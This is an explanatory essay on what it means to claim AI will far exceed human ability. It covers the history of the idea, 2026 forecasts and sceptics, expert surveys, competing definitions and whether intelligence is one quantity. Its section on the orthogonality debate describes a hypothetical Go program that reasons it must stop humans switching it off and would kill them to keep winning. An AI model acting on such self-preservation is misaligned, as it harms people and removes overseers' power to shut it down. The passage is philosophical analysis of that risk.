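# What it means to say that AI will become vastly more capable than humans

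## Who says that AI will far exceed human ability, and what do they mean by it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, from proving theorems to running a company. For most of the idea's history, only a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed it. In 2026, the heads of large AI companies predict when it will arrive and some members of the US Congress want to ban it, while many researchers think the discussion goes beyond the evidence.

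Two other terms often come up in discussions of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system roughly as able as a human across most cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, plays the board game Go better than any human, but it can do nothing else, so it isn't general enough to be an AGI or an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

An intelligence explosion is one way AGI might become ASI. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, and an AI system might become better at it than the people who built it. It could then design a better successor, which could do the same, and each round may take less time than the one before. Whether the process keeps accelerating or stalls depends on whether each gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. People can expect superintelligence without expecting an explosion,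 because larger computers, a new kind of algorithm or very large groups of cooperating AI systems might produce it more slowly.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012). The usual starting point, though, is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned that it could design better machines than people can, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought somebody would probably build such a machine by the end of the twentieth century.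 It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the idea of a point beyond which forecasting fails. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument at length and called that point "the Singularity". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also made a distinction that later writers often miss, between a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity", and one that is better in ways that speed alone can't provide. He complained that most speculation considered only the first kind.

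The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the problem of control central to the discussion. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". According to Wikipedia's article on the subject, *Superintelligence*, he argued that such a system would follow human-level AI surprisingly quickly and would be hard to restrain.

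Good's deadline passed without his machine. Vinge's has about four years to run.

### Who makes the claim in 2026, and who doubts it

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 there would be systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* set his remark beside Elon Musk's prediction of an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the era of AGI might be beginning, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects "broadly superhuman" AI around the end of 2027, by which he means systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every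 field. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* notes that this is his personal forecast and not the company's.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Google DeepMind, makes a more careful case. It argues that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, and it reserves the term ASI for systems that can do more than large organisations of human experts. Much of its reasoning starts from computing power. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these rates give an 11.25-fold yearly increase in "effective compute", which the report rounds down to tenfold. Ten more years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

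That figure measures an input, computation, and nobody knows how much ability more of it will produce. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this. If each further step needs exponentially more computation, ability will rise slowly even as computing power multiplies. They also accept that present methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

Campaigners take the claim seriously and want to stop the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has a petition to halt it, and the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark of MIT gave the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said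 they would introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

These people are not all predicting the same thing. Amodei's prediction could come true while Tegmark's cluster is still far off, so summarizing both as "superintelligence is near" misrepresents at least one of them.

The doubters also disagree with one another. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and his co-author Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects may be profound but will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that making these models bigger will ever produce reliable reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the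 general capabilities of humans.

Narayanan's position has a large exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, he defended the "normal technology" view "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI systems improve themselves, which is roughly Good's mechanism. So he and the believers disagree partly about whether such a break is coming and how much it would change outside the laboratory. Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

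Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see unreleased systems, but they also have careers and often money at stake, and 25 interviews are too few to separate these two influences.

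### What researchers answered when asked

Surveys include experts beyond the prominent voices, but few cover superintelligence; most are about when machines will match people. In the best-known exception, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short online questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" and coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how likely it was that, within two years of that point and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

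| Group | Replies | Median probability within 2 years | Median probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
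| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but the table supports a weaker claim. People who had come to a conference on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median probability for superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 90%. The most-cited authors put it at 50%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also notes the AGI group's large share of the sample, and adds that its members typically expected HLMI sooner than the other respondents did. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the two most responsive groups came, which may also matter. Answers varied widely, with a mean of 62% for thirty years and a standard deviation of 35 points.

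The wording was vague, as such wording nearly always is. It didn't specify how large a difference counted as "greatly". Müller and Bostrom conceded that it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most" professions, and one expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, later asked senior researchers honoured as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports that, of the four possible answers, nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". The choices were crude, since respondents thinking of 30 years and of 300 had to give the same answer, but the poll did let people reject the premise, which Müller and Bostrom's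 question on superintelligence did not.

A larger sample comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median respondent also gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically in that period, for example tenfold, and thought an argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong.

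The difference between the 60% and the 75% from a decade earlier doesn't show that experts had become more doubtful, because the two surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts uses HLMI for something much stronger, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it counts the years from a later and more advanced starting point. It also sets a higher bar for far surpassing people, since it asks about all professions rather than most. The samples have little in common either. About the only conclusion both surveys support is that the median respondent thought machines would more likely than not far surpass people within a generation of matching them.

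Forecasts of when AI will match humans have quickly moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents in 2022 saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, while those asked in 2023 saw the same chance by 2047. The date was 2042 in the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, lists 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 people in the final analysis.

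Another result from the same round is a reason to be cautious about all these dates. Asked when every occupation could be automated, the researchers gave 2098, 56 years after their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. It is hard to see how machines could do every task but not every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the gap. Plausibly, many respondents have no settled forecast and form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It is also unclear which way the samples lean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. The team behind the 2024 round suspects that it reached too few people at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

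A newer and much smaller poll asked directly about superintelligence. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, relays the results. Asked about a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, 5.9% said it already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. For AGI, 22.3% said it already exists. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the researchers disagreed even about whether such systems exist yet.

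### Where AI stands in autumn 2026

Part of the reason is that present systems have jagged ability: they are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. The list of tasks they do well has grown quickly. Leading models outscore experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list more recent results. AI systems have proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. They have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, and have found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language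 to another in under two weeks. Some of the mathematics and Linux work still needs outside checking, because the cited source is OpenAI, which built the systems, but even if some of those claims are overstated, no single person could do all of this.

Evidence for the lower end is more scattered and anecdotal. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that people are still better at skills like multitasking, and that AI will need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. Physical work is a clearer case. Even Lin, who is confident about 2027, says that replacing manual labour at scale would first require companies to build better robots and then to manufacture billions of them. Genewein and colleagues judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count as AGI. They conclude that by the time a system matches an ordinary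 person on most cognitive tasks, it will already be far better than people at many of them, which means that AI would not pass through a distinct human-level stage.

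## What must the claim specify before it can be true or false?

Nobody can check the statement "AI will be far more intelligent than humans" until it specifies six things: the tasks; which humans the system has to beat, and whether they can use tools; the resources each side gets, such as time, money and number of copies; how large the margin must be; how reliable the system must be; and whether it has to do the job in the world or only score well on a test. Changing any one of these can make a true claim false.

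### The six items

Suppose a company has built a program that looks for mistakes in tax returns, and claims the program is better than humans. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The company tested the program on old returns from salaried employees, after planting 100 mistakes in them. The program found 92. A typical accountant, working without software and with an hour for each return, found 85. On these terms the company is right. Each row below changes one item and keeps the other five.

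| Item | Change | Program | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The returns come from family businesses with income abroad | Finds 60 | Finds 75 |
| Comparison group | The accountant may use ordinary checking software | Finds 92 | Finds 96 |
| Resources | The accountant has a day for each return | Finds 92 | Finds 97 |
| Margin | "Better" means missing at most half as many mistakes | Misses 8 | Misses 15 |
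| Reliability | At most one return in 1,000 may come back with a made-up figure | One in 200 | One in 5,000 |
| Test or world | Real clients have lost half their receipts, and the accountant can ring them | Finds 70 | Finds 80 |

The program is the same in every row, and in every row the company's claim is false.

Choosing the tasks is harder for a general system than for a tax program, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed a scale with five levels of performance, from roughly that of an unskilled person to better than every human. They rate narrow and general systems separately, but leave open which tasks to test a general system on and what share of them it has to master. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people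 who count as generally intelligent can't do everything either. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, which is sensible but means that a system could pass one year and fail the next without having changed.

Some tasks have no obvious winner. In chess one player's gain is the other's loss, but a landlord and a tenant negotiating a lease can both do well or both do badly, and a landlord who holds out for the highest possible rent may end up with no tenant. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, acknowledges that it isn't always clear what "superhuman" would mean in such games. Its own definition has three conditions: the system outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, that player never outperforms it in any, and human experts never judge its play to be below average. A system that won only at backgammon and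 tied at everything else would meet this definition but fall far short of what Good had in mind.

The comparison group can make a claim sound stronger than it is. A program that writes mediocre Hungarian is better at writing Hungarian than 99% of humans, because more than 99% of humans can't write it at all. Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system only with adults who have the skill, so they would compare its English with that of literate, fluent English speakers. Amodei predicts systems better than "almost all humans at almost all things", without restricting the comparison in this way. Most people can't do most specialised things, so on a literal reading his standard is lower than it first appears, and well below Lin's standard of the best human expert in nearly every field.

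The claim must also specify which tools the humans in the comparison may use. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a person driving without modern safety aids would tell us little, because hardly anyone has to choose between the two. They suggest that which tools to allow may depend on the task. But if the humans are allowed to use AI tools, the comparison is partly between one AI system and another.

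People who make the claim rarely mention resources. A system might solve a hard problem by making 10,000 attempts and keeping the best one, while a competing mathematician gets an afternoon. Whether that makes the system better at mathematics depends on what the claim is for. Someone who only wants the proof won't care how many attempts it took, unless they cost more than a year of the mathematician's salary.

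Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. If a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another, it will finish 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A person who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so about 90% of the time, even though the two look almost equal on single steps. Morris and colleagues argued that breadth wasn't enough to make the language models of 2023 AGIs, as long as the models could write code or do mathematics but not reliably get it right. They were responding to two researchers who had argued that these models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks.

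They are firmer about tests, arguing that a system that has shown it can do the tasks should count even if nobody has put it to work, because laws, costs and public attitudes can keep a capable system out of use. But their own example shows that a system can be more capable in tests than it is for most users. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults, but added that in practice it might only match the typical skilled adult, because most users couldn't write instructions that got the best out of it. Some users bought instructions from specialists.

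A claim can specify all this in advance. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) sorts tasks into families, gives each task a scoring rule and a required quality, and counts a family as covered when its average score reaches a threshold. Every system works under the same rules for counting costs, and testers deliberately change web pages and interfaces to check whether the system can still do the tasks. A claim in this form is an improvement because it can be false. But someone still has to choose the families and thresholds, and Chojecki uses synthetic experiments to place present systems on the scale, so the scheme hasn't settled any dispute.

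### Five definitions side by side

The best-known recent definition comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The table compares it with four others: Good's from the 1960s, the one in Bostrom's book, the top level for general systems in Morris and colleagues' scale, and the threshold Google DeepMind researchers set in 2026. A dash means the definition does not specify that item.

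| | Good | Bostrom (2014) | Morris and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All intellectual activities | Virtually all domains of interest | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |
| Comparison group | Any man, however clever | Humans | Every human; tools undecided | All humans | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts with 2010 technology |
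| Resources | – | – | – | – | Humans get ten years; the system takes a tenth of the time or less |
| Margin | "Far" | "Greatly" | Any | "Significantly" | Any in quality; about tenfold in speed |
| Reliability | – | – | – | – | "Reliably" better |
| Test or world | – | – | A demonstration is enough | – | – |

Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute leave the same three rows blank. They specify roughly which humans AI must outperform and at what, but not the conditions of the comparison. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is a little more exact about which humans. It compares superintelligence with "the best human brains in practically every field", and includes general wisdom and social skills among the fields.

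The top level in Morris and colleagues' scale requires no margin, so a system that was slightly better than the best human on most tasks would count as superintelligent. The scale only ranks performance, which doesn't require a unit of measurement. Calling a system "greatly" better does require one, and a later section covers whether anyone can supply it. Morris and colleagues also count abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any system that could do these things would outperform everyone at them, but there would be no human score to measure its lead from.

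In the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence, "all humans" can mean each human individually or all humans working together, which are very different standards. The definition appears in an explanatory paragraph, not in the statement people sign, which calls for a prohibition on "superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and there is strong public support. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has a weaker definition, AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, with no margin specified. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened the definition to AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", which includes a margin but doesn't specify the tasks.

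A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and did badly at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. Such imprecision is less of a problem in a petition than in a law.

Genewein and colleagues' bar is the highest in the table and the most complete. They compare AI with groups of people partly to avoid deciding where one AI system ends and another begins, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They concede that a system that only matched experts, but did so in every field, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. It would fall short of their bar, but it would exceed any individual in breadth, since no one is an expert in law, surgery, Finnish and fluid dynamics at once.

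### A human baseline that moves

It is hard to define superhuman ability without a date, even if the 2010 in the DeepMind definition looks arbitrary, because human ability changes. People with textbooks, computers and search engines can do things that equally clever people a century ago couldn't, and each new tool raises the standard a machine has to beat. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case. If humans may use whatever they can invent, they can always match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task, so no system could ever count as superhuman.

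Genewein and colleagues solve this by fixing the human side of the comparison. They imagine tens of thousands of experts, about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. These experts have the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010, and ten years to work on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that this is not enough for the experts to build an ASI first and have it solve the problem.

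A system measured against a frozen baseline might beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to the experts of 2026, who have AI tools of their own. The claim "this is an ASI" would then be true by the definition but would mislead a company deciding whether to keep its research staff. A baseline that moves with the tools people have would help the company more, but then the same system could be superhuman one year and not the next. The choice of baseline depends on whether the purpose is to track what machines can do or to predict what will happen to people.

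Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs about as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. A system can outperform humans without meeting this definition. Suppose a system scores 95 on some set of problems, the best experts score 80, and the experts working with the system score 98. The system beats the experts comfortably, but their help still improves the result.

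They rejected it for two reasons. It would set the bar higher, potentially much higher if people with AI tools can keep contributing far into the range of superintelligence. The word "obsolescence" also makes it easy to overlook that somebody would still have to use a powerful ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile, even if humans could add no more thinking to it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

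Two systems could both meet one of these standards and have little else in common. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. In Bostrom's example, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and its makers can improve it by adding more minds or organising them better. Large companies and scientific fields are weak versions of this.

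A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, however long they take. Bostrom compared its advantage over humans to humans' advantage over other animals. *Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that such a system is at least as fast as a typical human mind.

Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence would be good at different tasks at first but could eventually do the same ones, since each could build the others. A fast mind could spend a thousand subjective years designing a qualitatively smarter one. This assumes that human-quality research can find the better design given enough time. If it can't, the fast mind will stay at human quality indefinitely.

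A system doesn't need quality in this sense to be superhuman. If 2,000 copies of one AI system, each exactly as good as a human expert, ran at 100 times human speed, they would do 200,000 expert-years of work in one year, as much as 20,000 human experts do in ten years. With some more copies, the system may clear Genewein and colleagues' bar in a tenth of the time if the work divides well, although no copy ever has a thought that a human expert couldn't have had. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, uses the same hundredfold speed in its picture of many cooperating AGIs, but it also assumes that each one is much more capable than the top human expert, which isn't necessary for a very large advantage.

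Adding workers is a poorer substitute for speed than you would expect from the arithmetic. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed are only a little quicker than one. More workers help when a job can be split into parts, but even then they have to spend time telling each other what they have done. Groups do have the advantage that their members know different things, but two thousand copies of one expert lack it unless somebody trains them differently.

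In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter was much more pessimistic about adding more scientists. He had counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. By his guess, the number of scientists grew about as much, which would mean that adding them had achieved almost nothing. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done. He had done one himself, and each experiment after it was far more complicated. The count is weak evidence because it wasn't in the post and others couldn't check it. If the decline happened because science is bad at organising and absorbing work, a better-organised collective of AI systems could avoid the problem, but not if the remaining discoveries are harder.

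What makes speed and numbers plausible routes for AI is that digital systems can gain both in ways that brains can't. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, and all of them grow with more computing power:

- **Input and output:** present language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing:** more computing power can make a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
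- **Memory:** a system can keep far more in working memory than a person and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from particular hardware:** a system can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running, or spread over several.
- **Exact copying:** its operators can copy not only the program but everything it has learned, and can pause, back up and restore it.
- **Shared experience:** what one copy goes through can become training material for all the others, and identical copies can even share the raw adjustments that learning makes to them.

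Copying and shared experience are the advantages with no real human counterpart. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade and produces one surgeon. A trained AI system can be copied, skills included, onto as many computers as are available to run it, and what one copy learns in the morning could reach the rest by evening. Humans have to pass on what they know through speech and writing, which are slow and lose a good deal of it. Shared experience also has a limit, because watching an action isn't the same as choosing it, so a record of what another system did can be an incomplete lesson in making decisions.

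According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom compared neurons with electronic components that work ten million times faster and exchange signals about two million times faster. A thought takes many steps in either a brain or a computer, and a program may need far more steps than a brain does, so we can't infer how fast a machine would think from the speed of its components.

Brains also have some advantages. In principle, analog computation could use less energy than digital, and a digital system has to convert signals to interact with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also relay Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from being able to say so little per second compared with what they can think, because this forces them to build compact models of the world and of each other. A machine without that limit may never need to form such models. Training on human writing seems to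 give AI systems some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

Most of the six advantages produce more or faster thinking. Memory is the borderline case. A system that can hold an entire legal code in memory may notice contradictions that no lawyer would find in a lifetime, and it is hard to say whether that is better thinking or only thinking about more material at once.

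### Two claims worked through

"This engine is far better than any human at chess" can easily be judged true or false once the six items are filled in. The task is to win games under the normal rules, not to explain moves to a beginner. The comparison group is every human, which in practice means the world champion, who must play without computer help because a champion who copied another engine's moves would be about as strong as an engine. Both sides get the same time on the clock, and the engine runs on one ordinary computer. The margin can be measured on chess's numerical rating scale. A long match tests reliability better than a single game, and the test hardly differs from real-world use, since both consist of playing chess.

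Morris and colleagues put the engines Stockfish and AlphaZero on their top level, as superhuman narrow AI. They put Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower. They call their placements approximate and don't explain this one, but the match result suggests a reason. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, which showed that it could beat the best human over six games but not that it was far better than any human.

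Tegmark's image is much harder to assess. He told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all of humanity combined "would certainly count" as superintelligence. He offered this as a clear case and didn't claim that anything less would fall short, so it would be unfair to treat it as his definition. But people repeat such images as if they were predictions, and this one leaves out most of what a prediction must specify before it can be true or false.

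The claim must specify the task, because adding more people helps much more with some tasks than with others. Eight billion people are hardly better at proving one theorem than the few hundred who understand the problem. But they know vastly more than any committee of experts about which streets flood, what a particular child is afraid of or what the neighbours will pay for tomatoes. Genewein and colleagues set their bar at outperforming a group that includes perhaps one person in 200,000. Beating that group would be nearly the same achievement as beating all of humanity if the task were proving the theorem, but a much smaller one if the task required local knowledge.

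The comparison group isn't clear either. All of humanity has never worked on one task together, so the comparison could be with people as they are, with their wars and duplicated effort, or with an imaginary humanity that cooperates perfectly and would be much harder to beat. Humanity in 2026 also owns AI systems. If people may use them, the cluster is competing partly against similar AI systems, and if people may use the cluster itself, they could do at least as well as it does. Tegmark also gives no time limit, cost, margin or level of reliability, and no one could actually run the comparison.

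A version that could be false might be that the cluster, given a research problem with a checkable answer, will solve it within a month more often than all the world's researchers would within ten years with the tools of 2010. This claim is much narrower than the original because it covers only research problems whose answers someone can verify. We still can't run the human half of the experiment on demand, but something close to it has already happened. Mathematicians have failed for decades to solve many famous problems, and a system that solved a large share of them in a month would have beaten a real collective effort. That test favours the machine, though, because it includes only problems that people failed to solve. A fair test would also need problems that people did solve within the ten years, and solutions that the system had never seen.

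## Is intelligence one quantity of which a machine could have more?

Intelligence is probably not one quantity, but most claims that AI will far exceed humans don't need it to be. A system can be better than people at every task on a list even if nobody can combine the results into one number. The objection that minds can't be ranked on a single scale is stronger against claims about how many times more intelligent a machine will be. It also raises the question of whether any system will be better at everything.

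### The case against a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. People tend to imagine intelligence as a single quantity like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius much further up and room for a machine beyond. But nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on such a scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways.

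Kelly argues that thinking consists of many abilities with no common unit, but this premise doesn't establish his conclusion on its own. There may be no fact about whether an octopus is more intelligent than a parrot, but a machine could still beat people at each ability. To rule this out, Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at their own jobs. He compares minds with physical machines, some of which can outrun or outlift us, though no single one beats an average person at everything that person does.

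Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with a given amount of resources, though, and an AI system can have far more resources than a human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a company can give an AI system many thousands of times as much power. An ordinary laptop is less efficient at arithmetic than a chip built only for that purpose, but it is still better at arithmetic than any accountant.

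Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, make a more technical case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Their first premise is that humans aren't general either. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for computers. They consider Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards. Their second premise is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each.

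Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They are right about that, but the theorem hardly affects the definitions of superintelligence in use, because it covers every mathematically possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and no one wants them solved. Bostrom wrote of "domains of interest", a long but finite list. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a generalist might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one. Under most definitions, that would still be one system.

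Their own goal for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is about as ambitious as superintelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. But a system might learn a new board game in a minute and take years to learn to fold laundry, so someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts.

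François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected in a 2017 essay that a mind's intelligence can't be separated from its situation. His summary of the essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, gives the premises that a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does. If so, improving the brain alone would change little.

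Situations clearly matter, but a comparison can keep the situation the same. If two chemists have the same laboratory, library and colleagues, and one solves five times as many problems, the difference must come from the chemists. A later section discusses how much the environment would limit what a far more capable mind could achieve. Chollet himself thought intelligence could be measured. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge and practice. This definition makes intelligence a quantity, but the result can change with the range of tasks chosen.

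### Does the argument for risk use the word in two senses?

The standard argument that superintelligence would endanger humanity may depend on a shift in what "intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis).

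Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, more of the kind humans have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. In their comparison, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

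Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. For the argument to work, the program has to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason for its thinking to stop exactly there. To threaten humanity, the program would have to consider more than the board, and a program that can consider the whole world should be able to reconsider its goal.

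Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a machine can consider a thought without accepting it. Suppose a machine that wants only to make paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one. On this view, all intelligence is instrumental, and "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises.

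Häggström's reply works unless there are moral truths that would motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever it wanted before. He leaves that possibility open, and Müller and Cannon say they could well be wrong somewhere. Their dispute matters a great deal for what a superintelligent machine would do, but much less for whether one could exist, because a machine that switched from valuing paperclips to valuing ecosystems after careful thought would be no less capable.

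### Better at everything, without a scale

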